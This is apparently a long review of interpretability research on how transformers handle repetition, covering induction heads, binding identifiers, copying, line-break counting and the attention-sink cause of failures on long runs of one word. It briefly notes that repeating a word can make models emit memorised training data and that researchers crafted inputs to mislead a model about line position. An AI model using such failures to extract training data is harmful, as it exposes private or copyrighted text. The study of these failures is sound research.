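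All of these networks also looked up each symbol in a single embedding table, which gives a symbol the same vector in every position. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, used a stricter test, in which the symbols at test time never appear in training. They proved that plain MLPs fail it even on the simple task of telling *AA* from *AB*. But Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, point out that the proof gives the network a separate input for every symbol in every position, so nothing connects *C* in first position with *C* in second. The proof does not apply to MLPs with a shared embedding table, and Tong and Pehlevan report that these do generalise on a task that the theorem had ruled out.

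Li and Webb's MLP and altered transformers all have an embedding table of this kind. The results show that attention isn't necessary for learning the ABA and ABB rules, but they don't show that a network could learn them without a built-in way to give two copies of a token the same representation.

For transformers, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that diverse data is enough on a large family of such tasks. With $n$ training samples, the error on unseen symbols is, with high probability, at most

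$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure (apart from a term that vanishes as $n$ grows), and $\rho$ measures diversity as one divided by the probability that a sample contains the commonest symbol. If each prompt draws four tokens evenly from a vocabulary of 50, $\rho$ is 12.5 and the second square root is 0.28. With 10,000 tokens it is 0.02. More prompts from a small vocabulary can't reduce this term. The theorem concerns very wide one-layer transformers that output a number and train only their last layer. For tasks where the answer is itself a symbol, the same paper proves that large transformers fail to copy a symbol they have never seen in training, unless a small addition to each attention head makes copying easier.

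Architecture mattered more in Chan and colleagues' experiments. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, never did better than chance at using the sequence, even with the data that worked for transformers. Tong and Pehlevan found that plain MLPs could match transformers on several short tasks but failed at one of them, fitting a line to examples in the prompt, when given more than 26. Li and Webb's prompts are only five tokens long, which may be too short to show where attention helps.

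### What the small models do differently from Llama3-70B

The small transformers use a rotation instead of symbolic induction and retrieval heads, and a probing experiment shows which layers perform it. Li and Webb used the same last two tokens in every prompt but varied their order. They trained a probe to identify the right answer on ABA prompts and tested it on ABB prompts, and also did the reverse.

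The right answer has a different role under each rule, so a probe that has learned to recognise a role will choose the wrong token under the other rule, while one that has learned to recognise the answer will still be right. In the first five of the 12 layers, the probes followed the role every time. Results were mixed in layers six and seven, where the rotation happens, and from layer eight on the probes followed the answer every time.

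In these prompts, though, the A token always comes first and the B token second. The early layers could represent "the first of the last two tokens", without any abstract notion of A.

Li and Webb suggest that a model might need more rules, and uncertainty about which one applies, to develop the rest of Llama3-70B's mechanism, but they haven't tested this.

They tested whether the effect of diversity extends to another task. The model reads two pairs and a query, such as *Alice friendly Bob tall Bob*, and should answer *tall*. They swapped the average vectors for "the query belongs to the first pair" and "the query belongs to the second pair". The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with larger ones. Both the transformer and an MLP reached 100%.

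Tying each token to one role, either name or attribute, lowered the flip rate from 100% to 44%. A shortcut probably doesn't explain this drop, because knowing that *Bob* is a name and *tall* an attribute doesn't reveal which attribute belongs to *Bob*. The model may have learned to match only tokens it had seen as names.

### From toy training to natural text

Training a model from scratch lets researchers change one property of the data and see whether the mechanism changes with it, which they can't do in a study of Llama3-70B. Li and Webb's results are strong evidence that diversity in the data can cause a model to learn a rule that it would otherwise learn much later or not at all. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for arithmetic in which the value of each token changes from one sequence to the next, so memorising values is useless. The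 transformers reached nearly perfect accuracy and generalised to unseen algebraic structures. The mechanisms they learned depended on the structure of the task, so a mechanism found in one toy task may not appear in a model trained on something else.

Natural text has a large vocabulary, but *the* and *Paris* seldom fill the same role. Li and Webb's models handled tied roles when the vocabulary was large, but their training data contained only examples of the rule. A language model is trained on patterns like *ga na ga* mixed with a lot of text that other statistics predict well.

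In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) partly linked the formation of ordinary induction heads to repetition in natural text. They trained two-layer models on a billion tokens of English web pages, selecting the pages to vary the share of training passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition led to stronger induction heads, and none formed when the share was 30%. Experiments with artificial data suggested that whether the heads form depends largely on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat. When the heads appeared depended on how much text the model processed in each training step but not on the model's size.

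This experiment concerns literal copying, which needs only repeated pairs. To find out why Llama3-70B has symbol abstraction heads, researchers could similarly remove passages with repeated abstract patterns from natural text and check whether the heads still form.

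## Whether a repeat is recorded by content or by position

Li and Webb could not determine from their probes whether the early layers of their models represent an item's role or only its position. A model that registers a repeat might likewise record the content ("this item again") or the position ("the item at that place again"). In ordinary text, both records usually lead to the same prediction.

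Swapping two items can distinguish a record of content from a record of position, as in the name task described earlier. The sentence *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to* should continue with *Mary*. Suppose a researcher runs the model on a version with the first two names swapped, *When John and Mary*, and patches its record of the repeat into a run on the original. If the record amounts to "John again", the model still answers *Mary*. If it amounts to "the first name again", it now refers to *Mary*, so the model should answer *John*.

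### Names and places in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran this test as part of a study of how GPT-2 Small completes such sentences. It is the study that first described the name-order signal that Makelov and colleagues later searched for. The model favours the right name 99.3% of the time, and the circuit behind this has 26 attention heads. The main steps are:

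1. At the second *John*, two duplicate-token heads attend to the first *John*, and two induction heads attend to the token after it. Both kinds write information about the repeat into the residual stream.
2. At the end of the sentence, four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this information from the second *John* and pass it on.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to. The signal from step 2 steers them away from *John*, so they mostly copy *Mary*.

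The induction heads would normally promote the token they attend to, which is *went*, but this circuit uses their output to indicate where the first *John* was. Wang and colleagues did not work out how it does this.

To separate the effect of the repeated name from the effect of its position, the researchers replaced the output of the four S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences. The table gives the average logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. A negative number means the model gives the repeated name a higher logit on average.

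| Name in the patched signal | Place unchanged | Place reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The swap described above is at the top right. Reversing the place alone is enough to make the model prefer *John* on average, whereas reversing the name alone only weakens its preference for *Mary*. Wang and colleagues fitted all six values with a simple sum,

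$$d \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,n$$

where $p$ is 1 if the place is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed, and $n$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The average error is 7% of the original difference. In this circuit, then, place counts for a little more than twice as much as name.

The information about position comes from the heads in step 1. Patching those heads from sentences with altered positions had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching them from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8%. So the heads that find the duplicate pass on its position but hardly anything about the name. The name signal presumably comes from the second *John*, since the S-inhibition heads attend to that token and can read the name from it.

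"Place" here probably means the distance between the two *John*s. The researchers patched in signals from sentences with a longer opening, which moved both *John*s further into the text but kept them equally far apart. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 before patching to 3.57 after.

This circuit gives some evidence that models represent repetition as such, because it contains heads that detect duplicates and pass on the result. These heads also attend to earlier copies in strings of random tokens, so they are not limited to names. But all six kinds of altered sentence contain a repeated name, so the experiment can't show whether the heads signal that the name is repeated as well as the name's position.

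The circuit steers GPT-2 Small away from any repeated name. If an extra sentence such as *Mary had a good day* comes between the two halves, both names are repeated, and the model gives the wrong one a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. An extra sentence about John has no such effect (0.4%). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also found that the circuit is incomplete. On its own, it reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference, but when they removed certain combinations of heads from both, the circuit and the model behaved very differently.

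### Binding identifiers

Keeping track of a repeat becomes harder when each item belongs with another. If a text tells us that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asks about Bob, the model has to find the earlier *Bob* and also the country that goes with him. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models do this with binding identifiers, which are vectors added to both members of a pair. In their notation, the states at a name $e$ and a country $a$ in pair $k$ are

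$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The first term in each sum is the content, and the second is an identifier that doesn't depend on the content. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose identifier is paired with Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA-30B, an open-weight model from Meta. First they averaged the difference between the states of second and first countries, which cancels the content and leaves the difference between the identifiers:

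$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

Then they added this vector to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the identifiers and leave the countries unchanged. The model now paired Alice with Thailand and Bob with France, and its accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the names' identifiers instead had the same effect. Swapping the identifiers of both the names and the countries should restore the original pairing, and accuracy returned to 97–99%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

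The last check makes this convincing. If the interventions had merely damaged the model, two of them would have done more harm than one.

The identifiers also transfer between tasks. The researchers replaced the identifiers in the capitals task with others, using three pairs, where guessing gives 33%. Identifiers estimated on the capitals task itself gave 88% accuracy, those from a task about fruit gave 80%, and those from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%. Identifiers from short biographies, in which the attributes are several tokens long, gave only 47%, and random vectors gave 31%.

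One of Feng and Steinhardt's results seems to rule out recording by position. They changed the position encoding of the stored states so that attention was computed as if Alice and Bob had traded positions in the text. The model's answers hardly changed. Doing the same with the countries had a small, gradual effect, which they attributed to a general preference for later items.

This shows that the model doesn't use token positions to match a name with a country, but it could still use the order of the pairs. In these experiments the first pair always gets the first identifier and the second pair the second, so the second identifier could well mean "second pair". The transfer results fit this reading, since identifiers from a task that lists all the names before any of the countries worked nearly as well as the original ones (87%).

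Binding identifiers appeared in every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families, and swapping them worked better in larger models. However, Feng and Steinhardt report a question-answering task for which the model binds items in some other way. Li and Webb designed their names-and-attributes task to look for the same mechanism in models trained from scratch, and they take the high flip rates in both transformers and MLPs as a sign of it. But each prompt contains only two pairs, so their swap also can't show whether the models give the pairs arbitrary labels or mark them as "first" and "second".

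### What happens as lists grow

Lists of two or three pairs are too short to show how far a model can rely on order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 groups of items and tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They extend the swap so that three possible records each predict a different answer:

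| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source text | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

The researchers save the state at the last token of the source text, just before the model retrieves its answer, and patch that state into the model's run on the original text.

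- If the state records a position ("the second pair"), the model should answer *jam*.
- If it records the content of the question ("the pair with Ann in it"), the answer should be *ale*. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism.
- If it already contains a pointer to the answer in the source text, the model should say *pie*. They call this the reflexive mechanism.

With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the other two mechanisms accounted for many of the rest. Many of the answers that none of the three predicted were items close to the position it pointed to, so the model seemed to represent position approximately. In tests of two of the models on every list length from 3 to 20, the middle positions became less reliable as the list grew.

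A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism because a token can't attend to later tokens. In *Tim loves tea*, the state at *Tim* can't contain any information about *tea*, so the model can't answer *Who loves tea?* by searching for a name whose state contains *tea*. A pointer to *Tim* has to be carried forward to *tea*, and from there to the end of the question. This fits the experiments, in which the pointer mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and matching on content mattered most when the answer came last.

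The pointer could be the answer itself, already retrieved. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source text so that its answer was *cod*, which isn't in the original text. Patching at the same layer no longer produced the source's answer, *cod*, but patching one layer later did. So at the earlier layer the state contains a reference that works only if the item is present.

They then combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the logit of each item $i$ in the list:

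$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise a single item. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ changes along the list. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, an item's immediate neighbour gets 14% as much support as the item itself, and if $\sigma$ is 3 it gets 95%, so position can then barely tell them apart. (These widths are only illustrative.)

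For Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities after patching, where 1 means identical. A formula in which position alone picks out one item scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability. Earlier accounts based on position alone were fairly accurate for the two or three pairs they covered but don't extend to longer lists.

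These experiments use prompts in which the mechanisms select different items. In an ordinary prompt they all select the same item, and when the researchers made position match one of the other mechanisms, the model consistently answered with that item. Imprecise position information therefore doesn't have to cause mistakes. It becomes more of a problem when content matching also weakens, as it did in Gemma-2-2B when the researchers put filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, position information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long inputs.

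### Copying strings longer than those in training

A model can also copy a whole string by position or by content. If it copies by position, it reproduces the 37th token after the 36th, whatever they are. To copy by content, it finds the tokens it has just written in the original string and copies what came next. Copying by position may fail on strings longer than any in training, because the model has never had to use the later positions, while copying by content may fail when part of the string repeats.

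The match is ambiguous only when a token appears more than once in the string. As with induction heads, matching longer runs of tokens helps, but the model then has to track several recent tokens, and it will still fail if the string contains two identical runs of that length.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a two-layer transformer can copy a string of length $L$ by matching runs of $n$ tokens, with an error no greater than the chance that the string contains the same run twice. For random strings over an alphabet of $D$ symbols, that chance is less than $L^2 D^{-n}$, so each extra token in the run makes the method far more reliable. By a rough count, about two-thirds of random strings of 1,000 letters contain a repeated run of four, but only about 4% contain a repeated run of five.

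Jelassi and colleagues also trained transformers with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. How well the models copied long strings depended on how they encoded position. Models with rotary encoding, which Llama and Pythia models use, did much worse on long strings than models with no explicit encoding or with one that favours nearby tokens. The best model, which copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly, used an encoding that the researchers had designed for their proof. In that encoding, some heads attend to only the last few tokens, and others attend to the whole string without any information about position.

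To find out how this model copied, the researchers planted a duplicate in each test string by overwriting one run of letters with a copy of another. Duplicates of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy began to drop with duplicates of five or more. The results matched those of a simple program that looks up the last five letters. So the model was copying by content, and it made errors when a long enough run of letters appeared twice.

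However, the encoding made it very difficult for this model to copy by position, because heads that attend to the whole string have no direct information about where anything is in it. The experiment is good evidence that a transformer can learn to copy by matching short runs, and that this works on strings far longer than those in training. It doesn't show that a model with rotary encoding, which has more information about position, copies the same way.

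Jelassi and colleagues compared transformers with Mamba, which compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as strings became longer than 50 letters. Among models trained on ordinary text, Pythia transformers were much better than Mamba models at copying passages from web pages, and the smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba at looking up numbers in a phone book of 70 or more entries. Both kinds of model did worse when the words of a passage were shuffled, but Mamba's performance dropped more. Pretrained transformers therefore seem to benefit somewhat from ordinary word statistics even when the prompt contains everything they need to copy.

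### The same repeats from two places

The position where the model has to respond also matters, not only the position of the earlier item. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, gave 13 open models a block that contained one word up to 30 times. The study measured the probability of that word both directly after the block, where the model could continue it, and in a new sentence after the block.

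Directly after the block, where Wang tested only three of the models, more copies made the word more likely, and the effect levelled off at about 20 copies. In the new sentence, the word's probability usually rose at first and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 22% after three copies and 6.5% after 30.

The study's main statistic makes this pattern look more universal than the evidence shows. For each word, Wang took the highest probability at any number of copies from 1 to 30, subtracted the probability at 30 copies, and divided the result by the highest probability. This measure was above zero in all 13 models, and in all 42 combinations of model, language and sentence in a further test with Spanish, Chinese, German and French. But it can never be below zero, because the highest probability is always at least as large as the one at 30 copies. Random variation would by itself make the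 average positive. In SmolLM2-1.7B, for example, the average drop was 14%, even though the average probability was still rising at 30 copies.

The average curves are better evidence. They peaked before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models and in 30 of the 42 further combinations. Wang also compared 3 copies with 30 in four of the models. The word was clearly more likely after 3 copies in two of them and more likely after 30 in OLMo-2-7B, while the result for the other model was uncertain. So many models do show the decline, but where it starts varies a great deal.

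Wang then tested these four models with other material in place of the 30 copies. The probability of the original word was below 0.1% with random words, with *table* repeated 30 times, or with no block. Words with related meanings raised the probability of the original word's synonyms, but the word itself stayed at 1–3%. The effect of the block therefore depends on exact copies, not on a general topic.

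That explains why the word becomes likely, but not why additional copies make it less likely. Blocks with more copies are also longer, and none of these conditions varies the number of copies while keeping the length the same. Three copies followed by 27 unrelated words would be a fairer comparison with 30 copies.

Copying heads can explain part of the contrast. Directly after the block, the current token is itself a copy, so an induction head can match it with earlier copies and promote the same word again. In a new sentence, the current token has no match in the block, so the model has to retrieve the word in some other way, and Wang reports that the attention to each copy shrinks as the number of copies grows. Separately, long runs of a single word blur the differences between its copies. Whatever the explanation, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model keeps a single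 count of how often a word has occurred and uses it everywhere.

### Keeping track of place in a line

Some things repeat at regular positions while the text around them changes. If a text has lines of at most 50 characters, each line break comes after roughly the same number of characters, but the words before it are nearly always different. The model can't predict the next break by matching earlier words, so it needs to represent how far along the line it is.

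In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They broke ordinary prose into lines of a fixed maximum width, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. To do so, it has to count the characters since the last break, although it receives only tokens, which vary in length.

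A linear probe could read this count from the residual stream after an early layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). The researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve, mostly contained in six dimensions, rather than along a single direction. Nearby counts have similar vectors, and the bends in the curve keep distant ones apart. With a single direction, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, while a separate direction for each count would take up many more dimensions.

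The same representation appears as ten features in a dictionary similar to that of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature is active over a range of counts, and neighbouring ranges overlap. For example, one responds from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so if both are active, the count is probably around 50. The ranges get wider further along the line. Classifiers trained to predict the exact count were typically off by about five characters. The model represents position in a line approximately, as it does position in a long list, and seems to do so less precisely as the count grows.

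Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this representation. Removing the subspace that contains the curve greatly worsened predictions of line breaks and had little effect on other tokens. They then changed the count directly in a text whose current line was 42 characters long. With $\mu_c$ as the average state at count $c$, the replacement was

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Li and Webb used the same kind of swap for roles. Here it changed whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six-dimensional part was enough. Each $\mu_c$ is an average over many different words, so the vector that produced the change can contain very little about any particular word. The researchers later used their account of line breaking to write text that misleads the model about its position in the line.

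## Why long runs of one word make models fail

When someone asks a language model to repeat one word many times, it may do so for a while and then switch to unrelated text. ChatGPT and the first two generations of Meta's Llama models have all done this. The failure is unexpected because induction heads are well suited to repeating a word, which should make it one of the easiest tasks for a transformer. The failure has also had security consequences, because the unrelated text sometimes includes memorised training data.

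In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trace the failure to how a model recognises the beginning of a text. The first attention layer marks the first token. A few neurons greatly enlarge the vector of any token with that mark, and later heads attend heavily to that token. The first layer gives the same mark to identical tokens in a long run, so the neurons enlarge their vectors too.

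### How a model marks the first token

In most transformers, many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call such a position an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) averaged the attention each head gives to the first token of a 64-token text, and counted the head as having a sink if the average was above 0.3. On ordinary text, 92% of the heads in Llama-2-7B and 99% of those in Llama-3-8B had one.

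A sink is useful because attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to attend to something. The first token's value vector has an unusually small norm, so attending to it changes the residual stream very little. The idealised induction head described earlier uses the start marker as a sink when it finds no match.

The model first has to recognise which token begins the sequence. Llama 2 can only do this indirectly, because its rotary position encoding affects how strongly tokens attend to one another but doesn't add a position to the residual stream. Yona and colleagues found that in the first attention layer, a token's query and key are nearly perpendicular, so its attention score for itself is low and it attends to earlier tokens if there are any. The first token has none, so all its attention goes to itself, and its output is marked as the first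 token's by containing only its own value vector.

The feed-forward blocks turn the mark into an attention sink. In Llama 2, a single neuron in the first block can perfectly separate first tokens from later ones. In the next block, two "sink neurons" respond to the mark by adding a very large vector to the residual stream. This changes the direction of the first token's key so that it lines up with the queries of most other tokens. Gu and colleagues attribute the first token's high attention scores in Llama-3-8B to this alignment.

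### Why many copies look like one

Suppose that a text consists of a fixed prefix of $k$ tokens followed by $n$ copies of *trout*. At the last copy, a head in the first layer computes a weighted average of the value vectors so far. All the copies have the same value vector $v$, since rotary encoding leaves values unchanged. Let $p$ be the average value vector of the prefix, and suppose each prefix token gets $w$ times as much attention as each copy of *trout*. Then

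$$s_n = \frac{kw}{kw + n}, \qquad \text{average} = s_n\,p + (1 - s_n)\,v$$

where $s_n$ is the prefix's share of the attention. If *trout* stood alone, the average would be exactly $v$. The smaller $s_n$ is, the more the last copy looks like a token with nothing before it.

The shares below assume a prefix of five tokens and $w = 20$, a value that makes the head weight other tokens much more heavily than *trout*. The numbers are only illustrative.

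| Copies of *trout* | Prefix's share of attention | Share of all copies together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 99.0% |

A stronger preference for other tokens would only delay this, because $w$ is fixed and $n$ can keep growing. Eventually the average gets close enough to $v$ that the sink neurons respond as if *trout* were the first token.

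Without a prefix, every copy of the repeated token has the same vector, because any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. Gu and colleagues prove this for rotary and several other position encodings. When they gave models one random token repeated 64 times, no head in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B had a sink on the first token. Every position had an enlarged vector, so attention spread across all of them. In GPT2-XL, 62% of heads still had a sink, compared with 77% on ordinary text. GPT-2 adds a different vector to the stream at each position, so its copies of a token are not identical.

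### The convergence theorem

Yona and colleagues extend the averaging argument to a complete transformer $T$ with any fixed number of layers. If $S_n$ is a fixed prefix followed by $n$ copies of a token $x$, and $S^*$ is $x$ alone, then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \big\lVert T(S_n)_{\text{last}} - T(S^*) \big\rVert = 0$$

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The prefix stays the same length as $n$ grows.
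- The position encoding is bounded and acts only on queries and keys.
- Attention scores are bounded, so no single token's share of the attention can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$ for some constant $\delta$.
- Each layer is Lipschitz continuous, which means that a change in its input can alter its output by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

In the first layer, the two attention outputs differ by at most $2rk\,e^{\delta}/n$, where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector. Doubling the number of copies halves this bound.

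The proof for several layers leaves out that, in later layers, the last copy also attends to the earliest copies, whose states still contain a lot of the prefix. The theorem still holds, because any fixed number of early copies also gets a shrinking share of the attention as the run gets longer.

If the two states converge, so do the predictions. After enough copies of *trout*, the model should predict whatever it would predict if the entire text were a single *trout*, which could be almost anything. This may be why the continuation has nothing to do with the request. However, the theorem only describes a limit, so it doesn't give the number of copies a real model needs.

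In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved an earlier theorem: if a text's last token is repeated once more, the final states of the original and the extended text become arbitrarily close as the text grows, provided that the influence of position fades to zero with distance. The rest of the text can be anything, whereas the newer theorem needs a fixed prefix but assumes less about position. For a run of one token after a fixed prefix, the newer theorem implies the older conclusion, because the states after $n$ and $n + 1$ copies approach the same vector.

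Computers store activations with limited precision, so beyond some length the two states become indistinguishable and the model can't count the copies correctly. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that the difference was already close to the limit of precision for strings of about 50 ones. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart. When they asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the string reached a length of about 300. It did much better when the zero came first.

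### Evidence from real models

Yona and colleagues compared the first attention layer's output for a word on its own with its output for the same word repeated after a short prefix. In Llama-2-7B, the two outputs became very similar within 500 copies for all four words tested. The repeated words' vectors also grew towards the size of the start marker's vector, and these words received about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence.

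These are only correlations, so the researchers also took the neurons that add the largest vectors at the start marker and set them to zero. In Llama 2, this made the vectors of both the start marker and the repeated words much smaller. This is good causal evidence that the same neurons enlarge both, but it doesn't show how zeroing them affects the text the model writes.

Llama-1-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B also have one or two sink neurons in an early layer. Llama 1 needed the fewest copies to create a sink and Llama 3 the most, almost nine times as many. But Yona and colleagues say that the first attention layer behaved as described above only in Llama 2. Even in Llama 2, some words never produced a sink. The theorem applies to those words too, so they may need longer runs, or may not become strong sinks even when they stand alone.

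A more recent study tests the marking step more widely. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, took ordinary text without a start marker and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. They then used the measure from Gu and colleagues to see how many heads had a sink there:

| Model | Heads with a sink at token 16 | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
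| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Intervening in just three early layers produced at least 90% of this effect. Changing the position encoded in the first token's key did little to weaken its sink. An unmixed attention output therefore seems enough to create a sink in several model families, although the effect in Mistral is small.

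Kiya and colleagues also found that when all 64 tokens were the same, Llama-3.2-3B enlarged the vectors at every position. When they placed one different token near the beginning, the effect largely disappeared at later positions. This fits the averaging argument, since one different token can still get a sizeable share of the attention in such a short text. The results were similar in Llama 2 and Qwen2 but weaker and less consistent in Mistral and Pythia.

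### Correcting the failure

If sink neurons cause the failure, keeping them inactive after the first token should prevent it. Yona and colleagues left the first token's sink in place, took a sink neuron's activation at the second token, where there is normally no sink, and used that value at every later position. The model then continued to repeat the word in examples where it had previously produced unrelated text. This connects the neurons to the model's behaviour, but a few examples don't show how often the correction works.

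The correction had little effect on ordinary performance. The researchers tested Llama 1, Llama 2 and Mistral on five standard benchmarks, and scores changed by less than one percentage point in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The largest drop was 1.8 points, for Llama 1 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The researchers call the changes negligible, which seems right for the Llama models, but Mistral's score fell on all five benchmarks, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Earlier work cited by Gu and colleagues found that sinks can also form later in a text, on words with little meaning, and the correction would remove those too.

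The correction lets the model distinguish many copies of a word from a single copy, but it presumably doesn't help the model distinguish 1,000 copies from 1,001. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fix the underlying weakness of transformers.

### What the mark represents

In ordinary text, the mark reliably identifies the first token, because only that token has nothing else to attend to. But the layer detects that nothing different is mixed into its output, which is also true of a long run of identical tokens, so the layer can't distinguish many copies of a token from one. Some mixtures of different tokens also get the mark, so the mark isn't specific to exact repetition.

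A sink neuron is strongly active on the first token, before anything has repeated, as well as on very long runs of one word. It therefore doesn't specifically detect repetition, though comparing its activity only on varied text and on long runs could suggest that it does. The failure on these runs is weak evidence about whether the model represents repetition elsewhere, because another component could detect the repetition correctly while the sink neurons disrupt what the model does next.

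Models can also fail on repeated words for other reasons. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models to count ten copies of a word. Three answered incorrectly, and Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8. Linear probes trained on lists of 3 to 15 copies could still read the correct count from its residual stream with an $R^2$ above 0.99, but a late feed-forward block then replaced that count with the wrong answer.

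Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count but fails to express it. However, the probes may have detected only the length of the prompt, which increased with each copy and would have predicted the count just as well. Venkatesh also rules out attention sinks as the cause, mainly because attention was spread about as evenly over ten identical words as over nine identical words and one different one. This comparison is weak because both lists are highly repetitive. The conclusion is probably still right, since ten copies are too few for the averaging effect to matter much. Wang found that repeated blocks had different effects depending on where the model had to respond, and also does not attribute these effects to attention sinks.

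### Whether newer models still fail

Some newer models still produce unrelated text. In 2025, the database company Chroma asked Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen models to reproduce texts of up to 10,000 words that repeated one word or phrase, with a different one inserted at a single point. Every model became less accurate as the texts got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro began to output words and fragments that weren't in the original once texts reached several hundred words. Qwen3-8B began to do so at about 5,000 words, and in one case wrote about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach.

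Claude models failed differently, often repeating the word until they reached their output limit, as one might expect if they had lost count. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 declined between 2% and 3% of the tasks, so we don't know how they would have done on those. Chroma did not examine the models' internals, so similar behaviour may have a different cause. The results also don't cover the frontier models of 2026.

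Developers have since begun to design models with weaker sinks. Kiya and colleagues mention Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss as examples. Gu and colleagues found that no sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters when they replaced softmax with a function that doesn't force attention weights to sum to 1. In such a model, the contributions of a thousand copies add up instead of averaging out, so the convergence proof doesn't apply in its current form.

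## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from model internals

A model may repeat a word correctly a hundred times and then fail on a longer run, with no warning in its earlier output. Similarly, Li and Webb's small models scored near-perfectly on familiar prompts whether or not they passed the reversed-role test. Knowing how a model works inside should help a researcher predict which unfamiliar inputs it will get wrong. Two studies from 2025 tested this. They differ on whether the researcher has to know what causes the model's behaviour or only needs a reliable sign of it.

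### Two rules that agree on familiar strings

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. Two rules fit the training data:

- **Counting:** accept the string if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- **Nesting:** accept it if, in addition, $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no bracket closes before one has opened.

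| String | Counting | Nesting | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | Familiar data |
| `(()(` | reject | reject | Familiar data |
| `())(` | accept | reject | New data only |

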